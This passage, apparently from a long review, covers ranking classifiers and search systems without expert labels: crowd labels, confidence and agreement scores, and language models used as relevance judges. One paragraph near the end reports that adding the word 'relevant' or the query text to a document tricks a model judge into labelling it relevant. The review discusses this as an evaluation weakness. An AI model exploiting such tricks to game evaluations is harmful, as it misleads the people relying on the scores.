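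Jung and Lease also looked at how EM ranked the best classifiers, since earlier blind methods had often ranked the best search systems among the worst. On recall, EM had the top three in the right order. Of the five classifiers tied for first on accuracy, it ranked two correctly and put another sixth. C7 was the best on both precision and specificity, and EM ranked it fourth on each. (For precision, its rank is fifth in the paper's text but fourth in the table.) Jung and Lease found these results surprisingly accurate, but a list of ten leaves less room for large errors than the long lists of search runs did.

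### The two sets of expert labels disagree

Jung and Lease scored the classifiers on both sets of expert labels but did not compare the two rankings. C4 ranked ninth in accuracy on the Waterloo labels, at 47%, and tied for first on the NIST labels, at 69%. C5's accuracy was 67% on the Waterloo labels and 53% on NIST's. The standard error on 1,000 examples is about 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain differences this large. The difference in the share of relevant documents, about a third in the Waterloo set and half in NIST's, cannot explain them either, because C4's recall and specificity were both far higher on the NIST labels.

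The next table compares the Waterloo and NIST rankings, first by the printed scores and then by the tied ranks from Jung and Lease's significance tests. The tied ranks give the fairer comparison because the four estimates were also ranked that way.

| Metric | Printed scores: tau-b | Printed scores: reversed pairs | Tied ranks: tau-b | Tied ranks: reversed pairs | Tau of the four estimates with NIST |
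|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .69 | 5 | .61 | 4 | .60 to .69 |
| Precision | .62 | 7 | .74 | 3 | .68 to .86 |
| Recall | .57 | 9 | .64 | 4 | .69 to .72 |
| Specificity | .20 | 17 | .32 | 10 | .31 to .43 |

Rankings based on crowd labels, or on only the classifiers' own outputs, were about as close to NIST's ranking as the one based on Waterloo's expert labels. The estimates agreed only weakly with NIST on specificity, but no worse than the two expert sets agreed with each other.

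That supports Jung and Lease's conclusion less than it might seem to. The two expert sets cover different documents, so their disagreement reflects a change of documents as well as a change of judges. The estimates may have had an advantage if Jung and Lease calculated them on the documents that NIST judged. All five pairs that the two expert sets rank in opposite orders on accuracy involve C4. Something specific to C4 on the Waterloo documents may be responsible, but the printed results don't show what it was.

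The more serious problem is that an expert ranking this unstable is a poor standard for judging the estimates. On the NIST labels, the five best classifiers had accuracies between 68% and 70%. No method could be expected to order them dependably, and the significance tests rightly treat them as tied. That leaves the easier task of separating these five from C2, C5, C8 and C9, all of which except C8 were between 53% and 61% accurate. The experiment shows that the estimates can do this fairly well, but not that they can separate good classifiers from slightly better ones.

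### Similar tests on other systems

Jung and Lease left tests on other datasets to future work, and no later study appears to have repeated their full comparison of crowd and blind estimates on other classifiers. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) ranks pretrained image classifiers on unlabelled test sets, but it uses the classifiers' own predictions, without crowd labels.

An earlier study with many more classifiers gives stronger evidence for crowd labels. Nowak and Rüger (2010), in *How Reliable are Annotations via Crowdsourcing?*, used 74 entries that 19 research teams had submitted to a photo-labelling competition. Each entry marked which of 53 concepts, such as "indoor", "sunset" or "snow", applied to a photo. Eleven staff members at a German research institute labelled the same 99 photos, and Mechanical Turk workers labelled each photo nine times for five cents a time. Nowak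 and Rüger rejected about a tenth of the workers' submissions for leaving out required answers. They took a majority vote within each group and ranked the 74 entries against each set of labels.

| Metric | Tau: crowd majority and expert majority | Average tau: one expert and expert majority | Average tau: one expert and another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology score | .81 | .93 | .92 |
| Equal error rate | .92 | .91 | .88 |
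| AUC | .93 | .95 | .94 |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same. The ontology score grades each photo as a whole and gives partial credit for choosing a concept close to the right one. The crowd was about as good a substitute for the expert majority as a single expert on the equal error rate and AUC, but clearly worse on the ontology score. A tau of .81 means that about 260 of the 2,701 pairs of entries changed order, compared with about 95 for the AUC's tau of .93.

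The conditions were more favourable than in Jung and Lease's study. Recognising a sunset takes little expertise, and the "experts" were research staff with more detailed instructions and example photos. The workers did worse where the instructions mattered. For the season, the staff had learned to answer "no visual season" for most photos, while workers may have guessed, and their agreement was low. Nowak and Rüger wondered whether the equal error rate and AUC were sensitive enough, since the rankings barely changed even though the two groups disagreed considerably about some concepts. They also cautioned that 99 photos is a small test set.

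*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested the same question on language models instead of classifiers, using 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had each judged which answer in a pair was better. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed and the two experts agreed, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The resulting rankings of the six models were still identical (tau = 1).

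Jha then calculated how easily the ranking could have changed. The change in win rate from switching experts to crowd workers had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points across the six models. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, which gave them a 38% chance of changing places. When Jha redrew the comparisons at random many times, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples. If more models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance of at least one changing rank would rise to 86% with ten models and above 99.9% with 20. This extrapolation assumes that the shifts are independent and normally distributed, and six models are too few to test that.

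A change of rank somewhere in the list can be small, though, because swapping two adjacent models out of ten still leaves tau at .96.

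## Ranking classifiers by their own confidence

Many classifiers give a probability for each category as well as an answer. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence, so a spam filter that gives an email an 85% chance of being spam labels it spam with 85% confidence. An evaluator can use confidence with only one classifier, whereas measuring agreement between classifiers requires several.

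A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If all the classifiers were calibrated on the new data, an evaluator could rank them by average confidence without any labels. But neural networks are typically overconfident, and Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that networks calibrated on one kind of data are seldom calibrated on another.

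### Three scores

Let n be the number of unlabelled examples, k the number of categories, and p_ij the probability that the classifier gives to category j for example i. Then

average confidence = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ p_ij

Suppose a classifier answers five new examples with confidences of .98, .90, .72, .65 and .55. The average is .76, so its estimated accuracy is 76%.

Garg and colleagues' method also uses labelled source data, meaning examples like those in the classifier's training set. The evaluator picks a threshold t so that the share of source examples with confidence above t equals the classifier's accuracy on them. The estimate for the new data is the share of new examples above the same threshold:

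estimated accuracy = (number of new examples with maxⱼ p_ij > t) / n

Suppose the classifier gets seven of ten source examples right, and its confidences on the ten are .99, .97, .95, .92, .90, .85, .80, .70, .60 and .55. Seven of them exceed a threshold of .75. Only two of the five new examples exceed it, so the estimated accuracy is 40%. A simpler correction, called difference of confidence, subtracts the fall in average confidence (from .82 to .76) from the source accuracy (70%), which gives 64%.

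The nuclear norm also measures how widely the predictions are spread over the categories. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) introduced it for this purpose, because a classifier that copes badly with new data tends to put most examples into a few categories. The evaluator writes the probabilities as a matrix P, with a row for each example and a column for each category. The nuclear norm ‖P‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of it lies along each of its independent directions. Then

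score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) × n)

The highest possible score is 1. With four examples and two categories:

| Probability of "positive" for the four examples | Singular values | Nuclear norm score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0 | .71 | 1.00 |
| .5, .5, .5, .5 | 1.41, 0 | .50 | .50 |

Average confidence cannot separate the first two rows, but the nuclear norm penalises the classifier that calls everything positive.

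### One classifier on many datasets, or many classifiers on one

Researchers have mostly tested such scores by taking one classifier, running it on many datasets, and checking whether the score falls when accuracy falls. Ranking candidates is a different task, because it compares many classifiers on one dataset. A score can succeed perfectly at the first task and fail completely at the second, as with these two invented classifiers:

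| Dataset | U: accuracy | U: average confidence | V: accuracy | V: average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% | 86% | 97% |
| 2 | 80% | 84% | 76% | 93% |
| 3 | 70% | 76% | 66% | 89% |

For each classifier, confidence and accuracy have a Pearson's r of 1 across the three datasets. But V has higher confidence and lower accuracy on every dataset. Overconfidence does little harm when an evaluator compares one classifier's results across datasets, but differences in overconfidence between classifiers can reverse a ranking.

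Temperature scaling uses source data to correct for some of this. It divides a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that the network's confidence fits its accuracy on that data. For one network on new versions of the ImageNet photo collection, Garg and colleagues found that this reduced the average error of average confidence from 18 points to 6. The threshold method's error after the same correction was 0.8 points. But when the new images showed kinds of animal that belonged to a known category but were missing from the training set, its error was 11 points, compared with 26 for average confidence.

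These are all results for one classifier across datasets. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* tested 12 scores on both tasks. For the ranking task it used 13 datasets in three groups. The ImageNet group had 180 networks trained on ImageNet and 90 models that match images with text and had no training on the task. The group for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, had 65 networks. The third group came mostly from WILDS, a collection of realistic changes in data, with 45 networks for tumour detection and 66 for recognising animals. Spearman's rho between the scores and the classifiers' true performance was:

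| New data | Average confidence | Threshold | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photos, collected like the originals) | .71 | .99 | .94 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise added | .05 | .22 | .94 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images, tumour or not) | .19 | .11 | .77 |
| iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras) | .91 | .84 | .88 |
| Average of the three groups | .66 | .76 | .88 |

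On CIFAR-10, average confidence explained 89% of the variation in a single network's accuracy across versions of the dataset, but it was nearly useless for ranking 65 networks on the noisy version.

The nuclear norm was the most reliable score overall. It also did best on a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the list, averaging .90, .84 and .75 on the three groups. The threshold method did about as well on the first two groups (.92 and .82) but fell to .39 on the third. However, the pools were large and varied, which makes high correlations easier to reach. The nuclear norm's correlation was lowest on Camelyon17, the only one of the four datasets in the table with two categories.

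The threshold method's .99 on ImageNet-V2 may have little to do with the unlabelled data. The method's estimate equals the true accuracy on the source data by construction, so on very similar data it will rank the classifiers almost as their source accuracies do. The benchmark doesn't include source accuracy among its 12 scores, so it doesn't show how much the unlabelled data added.

### Accuracy and agreement "on the line"

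Source accuracy is often a good guide to performance on new data. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that across many datasets, classifiers' accuracies on source data and on new data lie close to a straight line. They called this "accuracy on the line". The line appears after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on source data) + b

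Finding a and b directly requires labels for the new data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often each pair of neural networks gave the same answer on the source data and on the new data. Whenever the networks' accuracies lay on a line, so did their agreement rates, with almost the same a and b. An evaluator can therefore estimate the line for neural networks from unlabelled data.

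On one set of satellite images, the line fitted to agreement rates had a = .954 and b = −.121, and the line fitted to accuracies had a = .952 and b = −.163. For a network with 80% accuracy on the source data, the agreement line predicts 75% accuracy on the new images and the accuracy line predicts 74%.

The formula ranks classifiers in the same order as source accuracy because it places every estimate on the same rising line. The agreement rates are useful because they show whether to trust that order. On Camelyon17 the line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, which correctly indicated that source accuracy was a poor guide there (it explained 26% of the variation in accuracy). Baek and colleagues also have a second method that uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data and can change the order.

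Agreement can also rank networks well when their confidence is badly calibrated. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports rank correlations of .979 and .926 between agreement and true performance on two image datasets where this was the case.

Baek and colleagues saw that the two lines don't match for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) later derived a mathematical model in which the slopes match but b can differ, which would distort the estimated accuracies without changing their order.

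Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, as they were for blind scoring. Developers now often start from one large pretrained model and adjust it lightly, so these classifiers agree too much on new data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the lines matched reliably only if each classifier's final layer started from different random values. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 15% of the true accuracy with different starting values, and 37% when the classifiers differed only in the order of their training data.

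Accuracy on the line may also be less common than the benchmarks suggest. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks leave out the changes that would break it. These are changes in "spurious correlations", such as a background that usually accompanies an object in the training photos but not elsewhere. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched popular test sets for groups of examples where the pattern fails. They found groups, some larger than half of the test set, in which classifiers with higher source accuracy did worse on the new data. An evaluator who measures accuracy only on the whole test set would miss this.

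### Does the unlabelled data improve on source accuracy?

In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) made this comparison for six models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had labels from one of three American collections and wanted to rank the models on a Spanish one.

Their method groups the unlabelled X-rays by the probability of pneumonia that a model gives them. For each group, it trains two simple classifiers. One treats the whole group as healthy and the other treats it all as pneumonia, and each also trains on labelled source images of the opposite category. The method then tests both classifiers on other labelled source images. If one does much better than the other, the group probably contains mostly one category. A model whose groups are purer gets a higher score.

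When the team first trained a small extra network for each model on the source labels, the method's Spearman's rho with the true ranking was .943 for all three collections, meaning that one neighbouring pair among the six models was in the wrong order. Ranking by source AUC gave 1.000, .943 and .829. The method had a clearer advantage when Larrea and colleagues cut the source images used for testing to 50. Its rho was then .88 against .71 for one collection and .68 against .61 for another.

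However, they shrank only the test portion of the source data and kept the training portion, which had about 30,000 labelled images in the largest collection. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen at a hospital with only 50 labels in total. They also resampled the Spanish X-rays to match the source's share of pneumonia cases, which an evaluator without labels could not do.

### Changes in class balance

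Some changes in the data make it impossible to tell which classifier is better. Suppose half of the posts in a labelled set break the rules, and a certain word appears in 90% of those and 30% of the others. The word therefore appears in 60% of posts. In the new data it appears in 87%. There are two simple explanations. Posts with the word may have become more common while each kind of post breaks the rules as often as before, which researchers call covariate shift. Or violations may have become more common (now 95% of posts) while violations and harmless posts each look the same as before, which they call label shift. Compare one classifier that flags posts containing the word with another that flags everything:

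| Data | Accuracy of flagging the word | Accuracy of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data | 80% | 50% |
| New data under covariate shift | 77% | 67% |
| New data under label shift | 89% | 95% |

The unlabelled posts and both classifiers' outputs are identical in the two cases, but a different classifier is better in each. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that no method can estimate accuracy correctly in every case without assumptions about the classifier or the kind of change.

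If the evaluator can assume label shift, they can estimate the new class balance from the probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes the two main approaches. One uses the classifier's error rates on source data, and the other alternates between adjusting the probabilities and re-estimating the balance, much like the Dawid–Skene method.

Rare categories are a particular problem for the nuclear norm. If a two-category classifier is always fully confident, its score is

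(√q + √(1 − q)) / √2

where q is the share of examples it flags. Accuracy does not appear in the formula at all. At the Bluesky rate of 2.7% unsafe posts, a perfect classifier scores .81, while one that flags half of all posts at random scores 1.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* measured the effect of imbalance for one network across versions of ImageNet. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest category had fewer than 40% as many examples as the most common one, but average confidence still tracked accuracy well. The nuclear norm did rank classifiers well on iWildCam, which has many categories of very unequal size, so imbalance may do less harm when there are many categories. Another remedy is to calibrate each category separately, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) do in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*.

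### Systems without usable probabilities

Some classifiers return only a label, and many commercial language models return only text. In these cases, an evaluator can use methods based on the answers alone, or learn from other models' results.

*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, using meta-learning. The researchers generated about 5.9 million labelled examples, some images and some questions to translate into SQL, and drew 30,000 test sets from them. They trained a small neural network, the evaluator, to predict a reference model's accuracy on a test set from a short list of numbers describing the model and measures of how far the test set differs from the model's training data. For a new model, the evaluator fits only the list of numbers, using the labelled examples, and then predicts the model's accuracy on the unlabelled data. If a model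 returns only text, a separate language model converts the text into numbers from which the evaluator can calculate the differences.

The average error was 3.7 points on SQL and 3.8 on images, compared with 9.6 or more for the other methods. For five language models treated as returning only text, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average error was 4.7 points, compared with 17.9 for the threshold method.

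Pham and colleagues measured errors in the estimated accuracies, not how well the estimates ranked the models. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with an average size of 3.7 points, two models whose true accuracies differed by five points would be ranked in the wrong order about 22% of the time. The ranking would be better if the errors tended to push all the estimates in the same direction.

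## Using language models as the labellers

An evaluator who cannot pay people to label a test set can use a language model instead. This produces pseudo-gold labels, as a vote among the classifiers does, but the language model need not be one of the classifiers being ranked. Most of the evidence on how well the resulting rankings match those based on human labels comes from studies of search, in which language models labelled documents as relevant or not and researchers ranked search systems rather than classifiers.

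### From guidelines to labels

The prompts in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025) show how a language model can do the labelling. The evaluator tells the model that it is a search quality rater and defines four grades. A passage gets a 3 if it is all about the query and contains the exact answer, a 2 if the answer is unclear or buried in other material, a 1 if it is related but doesn't answer the query, and a 0 if it has nothing to do with it. The evaluator then supplies one query and one passage and asks for a single digit. The evaluator repeats this for every pair, uses the digits in place of human grades, and scores each search system as usual.

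Some evaluators add a few human-labelled examples to the prompt, or ask the model to give its reasons before the grade. Farzi's method first has the model grade how exactly the passage answers the query, how much of the passage concerns the query, whether the two share a subject, and whether the passage gives useful background. A final prompt then asks for an overall grade based on those four. For the query "Do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?", a passage on overcooking lobster tails got 1, 2, 2 and 2, and an overall 2. A passage comparing the meat from different parts of a lobster got 1, 1, 2 and 1, and an overall 1. Both overall grades matched those of the human assessors.

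Labelling for a yes-or-no classifier is simpler. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether social media messages contained hate speech, and allowed only "True" or "False" as answers. They gave the models no definition of hate speech. An evaluator who wants to match an expert ranking would normally put the experts' own rules in the prompt.

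### How well the search rankings match

The largest collection of such labels comes from LLMJudge, a 2024 challenge in which eight teams, including the organisers, produced 42 sets of labels for the same 4,423 pairs of queries and passages. The pairs covered 25 queries from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2025) used each set to rank the search systems from that track and compared the result with the ranking from human labels. Kendall's tau was between .83 and .95. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of 31 systems, which has 465 pairs of systems. If so, the set that agreed best with the human ranking reversed about 11 of those pairs, and the set that agreed worst reversed about 40.

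The models agreed much less well with the human assessors on the labels, with Cohen's kappa between .06 and .29. Kappa was also a poor predictor of tau. GPT-4o's labels had the highest kappa and a tau of .90, while the set with the highest tau had a kappa of only .18.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested a different kind of labeller. A re-ranker is a model that takes the first results of a search and reorders them by how relevant it predicts they are. Meng and colleagues turned eight re-rankers into judges, either by reading off the "true" or "false" that some of them produce for each document, or by calling a document relevant if its score exceeded a threshold. They compared these judges with UMBRELA, a published method that prompts GPT-4o for relevance labels. The table gives Kendall's tau with the official ranking for UMBRELA and two of the re-rankers,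 using the "true" or "false" answers:

| Deep Learning track | Runs ranked | UMBRELA: MAP / MRR | Rank1-14B: MAP / MRR | monoT5-base: MAP / MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37 | .95 / .83 | .89 / .76 | .88 / .84 |
| 2020 | 59 | .93 / .84 | .89 / .85 | .80 / .81 |
| 2021 | 63 | .92 / .87 | .89 / .83 | .86 / .73 |
| 2022 | 60 | .91 / .77 | .94 / .75 | .81 / .61 |
| 2023 | 35 | .85 / .84 | .91 / .80 | .79 / .48 |

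MAP is mean average precision, here over the top 100 documents. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document in the top ten, averaged over the queries. One wrong label near the top can change a query's MRR from 1 to ½, which probably explains why tau is usually lower for MRR. None of the judges in the table reached a tau of .9 on MRR in any year. The small monoT5 model did much worse on the later tracks, which use a different document collection from the one it was trained on.

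### Experts and models on Brazilian legal documents

Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, moved the test to a specialised field and another language. They ranked 15 search systems on 46 queries about the regulations of Brazil's federal audit court. Four of the court's auditors graded 812 pairs of queries and documents from 0 to 2, and the rounded average of their grades served as the reference. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 then graded the same pairs, each with two different prompts. Kendall's tau with the reference ranking was:

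| Metric | Six sets of model labels | Each of the four experts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top ten | .79 to .87 | .90, .67, .85, .86 |
| Recall in the top ten | .77 to .85 | .92, .16, .89, .30 |
| nDCG@10 | .81 to .92 | .94, .54, .92, .54 |
| MRR | .83 to .94 | .92, .79, .85, .77 |

(nDCG@10 adds up the grades of the top ten documents, giving more weight to higher positions, and divides by the best possible total.)

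The second expert's labels moved one system from third place to ninth on precision, but the systems had similar scores. Under the reference labels, the third-placed system had 86 relevant documents among the 460 in its top tens, and the ninth-placed system had 76.

The comparison in the table, which seems to show that a model can replace an expert, is slightly unfair to the experts. The second and fourth experts left 99 and 87 pairs unjudged, and the metrics treat an unjudged document as irrelevant. The two experts who judged nearly everything did about as well as the models or better on most metrics. However, each expert's grades also went into the reference, which raises that expert's tau.

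Fernandes and colleagues recommend model labels for nDCG and MRR but not for precision and recall in the top ten. This warning may apply less to classifiers, even though precision and recall are among their main metrics. Each query in the study had only about 6.5 relevant documents, so one changed label could move a system's recall on that query by 15 points. A classifier's recall is usually computed over all the positives in the test set, so a single label matters less.

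In a follow-up, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, Fernandes and Pereira (2026) used Jev, a model that returns structured choices and cannot write text. Its labels gave a tau of .90 to .93 on nDCG@10 and MRR for the same 15 systems and for 16 others that search draft laws. Across the four collections that Jev labelled, its grades exactly matched the reference grades for only 53% to 65% of pairs.

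### Why rankings can agree when labels don't

Many of the disagreements are small, but kappa on four grades counts a 2 in place of a 1 as a complete miss, which partly explains the low scores. When Rahmani and colleagues reduced the grades to "irrelevant" and "anything better", the highest kappa in LLMJudge rose from .29 to .42.

In Farzi's test on the LLMJudge data, 39% of the model's grades matched the human ones and another 38% were off by one. Of the 1,009 grades that were off by two or more, 92% were too generous. The average grade from Farzi's entry to the challenge was 1.46, compared with .90 for the human assessors, yet its tau was .95. Farzi argues that the leniency applies equally to all systems. If so, it raises every score but leaves the order unchanged, as errors that are independent of the classifiers do.

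Equal leniency may hold for one metric and not for another. On an older TREC collection, the same method with the same small model, Llama 3 8B, gave a Spearman's rho of .97 on nDCG@10 but .35 on MAP. MAP treats each document as either relevant or not, so it may separate systems poorly when a lenient model rarely gives a 0. Adding up the four part-grades, instead of asking the model for an overall grade, raised rho on MAP to .67. Evaluators should therefore check agreement on the metric they will use for the ranking.

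Averaging over queries also helps model labels rank systems correctly. Suppose one search system is better than another by .05 on every query, and label errors add random noise with a standard deviation of .20 to the gap. The worse system then scores higher on 40% of individual queries. Averaged over 46 queries, the noise shrinks to about .03, and the worse system comes out ahead less than 5% of the time. This is why agreement is weaker on individual queries. Fernandes and Pereira cite a large comparison by Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues that found high correlations for average scores and lower ones for individual topics. The same should happen with subgroups of a classifier's test set. Model labels might rank spam filters correctly on all emails but wrongly on the 50 emails in Portuguese.

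Averaging cannot remove errors that favour one system on every query, and it helps less where the true gaps are tiny. Both problems are worst among the best systems. On precision in the Brazilian test, the top four systems had 88, 88, 86 and 86 relevant documents, and some of the model labels changed the order of several of them. But agreement at the top isn't always poor. On nDCG@10, systems in the first seven places moved by at most one place.

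### Tests on classifiers

Piot and colleagues ran the most direct test on classifiers. They used three collections of social media posts, one in Spanish and two in English, with between 9,133 and 20,109 posts each. Three people had labelled every post, and the majority label served as the reference. The researchers compared rankings by F1 on these labels with rankings by F1 on labels from three small open models:

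| Source of labels | Kappa with human majority | Tau: DETESTS (Spanish) | Tau: HateXplain | Tau: MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | .30 to .34 | .95 | .96 | .95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .02 to .05 | .93 | .85 | .79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | −.02 to .04 | .89 | .42 | −.75 |
| Majority of the three models | .02 to .07 | .91 | .83 | .74 |

Piot and colleagues conclude that well-chosen models can rank classifiers reliably even when the models are poor labellers. Their test does not fully support this, because the classifiers were simulated. The researchers made each one by flipping a different share of the human labels at random. The classifiers' errors were therefore independent of the labelling models' errors, and the classifiers differed only in how many errors they made. Real hate-speech classifiers fail on sarcasm, coded insults and quoted slurs, and language models probably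 get the same posts wrong. Real classifiers also differ in how they trade recall against precision.

F1 rewards classifiers for flagging more posts when the labels are random, which explains the tau of −.75. Suppose that 26% of posts are hateful and the labelling model calls a random half of all posts hateful. A perfect classifier flags 26% of posts and gets an F1 of 34% on those labels, while a classifier that flips a coin for each post flags half of them and gets 50%. Balanced accuracy would be 50% for both, so it would not rank the coin-flipping classifier higher. The distilled DeepSeek model agreed with people no more than chance on the collection where its ranking was reversed.

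Other evidence compares labels but not classifier rankings. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), labels from GPT-5 mini matched the original human labels for 86.4% of 7,838 texts written by language models. The model labelled 748 texts hateful that people had called harmless, and did the reverse for 270. According to the formulas for unequal error rates, ranking by plain accuracy with labels like these would favour classifiers that flag many texts, and balanced accuracy would be safer. However, the mismatch rate also varied with the model that wrote the text, so the errors didn't depend only on the category.

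The chest X-ray benchmark described in the first section gives a rough idea of how good language models' labels are for medical text. Most of its radiologists fully accepted the labels for fewer than four in ten images, though a single wrong finding was enough for an image to count as a disagreement. There still appears to be no study in medicine or content moderation that ranks real classifiers on both language-model labels and expert labels.

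### Soboroff's objection

Soboroff acknowledges that labelling for a typical TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks, and that someone has to train and monitor them. Soboroff still advises against using language models to write the labels for such evaluations.

Finding relevant documents and judging whether a document is relevant are the same problem, because both require predicting relevance. If a model were a good enough judge, its owner would use it as the search system. Using it to write the labels instead treats its answers as ideal performance, and no evaluation can show that a system is better than its labels. Today's search systems also tend to contain the same models that would write the labels. A better model released later will differ from the one that wrote the labels, so it will appear to be worse.

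Soboroff admits that human labels also set a ceiling, since an assessor is one fallible person. But search systems are supposed to imitate human judgment, so a human ceiling is at least an appropriate one.

The exception is a model that has learned from human judgments on the test topics themselves. It has information that the competing systems lack, so its labels may still be usable to evaluate them. A 2007 study that Soboroff co-wrote used such a model to extend an incomplete set of human labels. A later generation of systems could still outperform the model, however. Soboroff also thinks language models could be useful for spotting assessors' mistakes.

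### How users of model labels respond

Meng and colleagues accept the premise that judging and retrieving are the same task but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that researchers can reuse good re-rankers as judges instead of building new ones. Their re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in 40% to 50% of comparisons, which supports the premise but doesn't address the worry about a ceiling.

Farzi concedes that only people can ultimately decide what is relevant, and offers model labels as a way to speed up development. Fernandes and colleagues argue more narrowly that an evaluator who can afford only one human annotator may get a steadier ranking from a model, at least on nDCG and MRR. Neither position conflicts much with Soboroff's, since a developer choosing between two early versions of a system doesn't need labels that will still work in five years.

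The ceiling is also less strict for ranking than Soboroff suggests. Suppose that a language model labels a test set with two categories and is right on 90% of examples. Four invented classifiers would get these scores:

| Classifier | True accuracy | Score on the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| P, errors independent of the labeller's | 95% | 86% |
| Q, errors independent of the labeller's | 92% | 84% |
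| The labeller itself, entered as a classifier | 90% | 100% |
| R, wrong on half of the examples that the labeller gets wrong | 88% | 88% |

The labels rank P and Q correctly, even though both are more accurate than the labels. But the labels cannot be used to compare P or Q fairly with the labeller or with R, a classifier related to the labeller. R is the worst classifier, yet it scores higher than P and Q because it repeats enough of the labeller's mistakes. This problem is called circularity, and its size depends on how many mistakes the candidates share with the labeller.

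### How often models share mistakes

In the hate-speech test, the DeepSeek model was a version of the Llama model that its developers had trained further on DeepSeek's output. The two agreed with each other far more often than chance would predict (kappa was .42, .60 and .41 on the three collections), but hardly more often than chance with the human majority (kappa was never above .05). The majority vote of the three models ranked the classifiers less well than Nemo alone because these two could outvote Nemo, the only good labeller of the three.

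Models from different companies also agree with one another more than with people. On the Brazilian legal documents, a version of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more heavily was .63 to .91 between sets of model labels, .55 to .73 between experts, and .32 to .53 between a model and an expert. The .91 came from one model given two different prompts, but the .63 came from two models by different developers and is still higher than any figure between a model and an expert. Some of this agreement is shared leniency, which does little harm. When every expert who judged a query-document pair (up to four) called the document irrelevant, GPT-5 mini agreed only about half the time. Some of the agreement may also come from models reading ambiguous queries the same way, because the experts weren't told what the searcher wanted and interpreted some queries differently.

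Agreement among models is harmful when the systems being ranked are themselves language models. Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Maik Fröbe and colleagues, which found that judges modelled on UMBRELA favour search systems built on language models. Meng and colleagues measured the effect more directly by having each of the eight re-rankers judge nine search systems, which were BM25 (a standard keyword-matching formula) alone and BM25 followed by each re-ranker.

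Each judge tended to give the highest scores to the re-ranker it was made from, and then to others from the same family. The judge made from the smaller RankLLaMA model ranked that model first and the larger one second, while the judge made from the larger model ranked them the other way round. Judges from the RankLLaMA and monoT5 families rated each other's systems next best and rated the third family, Rank1, much lower, in some cases close to plain BM25.

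This is expected for the judges that use a threshold. Such a judge labels every document above a certain score as relevant, and the matching re-ranker sorts the documents by that same score. All the "relevant" documents therefore come first, and the re-ranker gets a nearly perfect result whether or not its scores are accurate.

The human labels in this test are biased too. On the 2019 track, TREC's assessors judged 95% to 98% of the documents in the top tens of the monoT5 and RankLLaMA systems, but only 81% to 85% for Rank1. Unjudged documents count as irrelevant, so Rank1's low official scores may be partly due to missing judgments, and the language-model judges that favoured it may have been partly right.

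Fernandes and Pereira used Jev to re-rank BM25's results. On short web passages, which a language model had labelled, nDCG@10 rose from .333 to .633. On long legal documents, which human experts had labelled, it rose only from .356 to .403. The larger gain on the web passages could reflect agreement between models, but the two tests also differ in document length and in how many results Jev reordered. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better ranking.

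Developers can also exploit the resemblance. Rahmani and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, who built a search entry with the same method that the TREC 2024 organisers had used to produce automatic labels. The entry scored consistently higher on the automatic labels than on human ones. Other researchers found that adding the word "relevant" or the text of the query to a document makes a model more likely to label it relevant, even if the rest of the document is random words.

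An evaluator can lower the risk by choosing a labeller from outside the candidates' model families. The Brazilian results suggest that some risk would remain, because models from an American, a Chinese and a Brazilian developer still agreed with one another more than with the experts.

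## Adding a small number of expert labels

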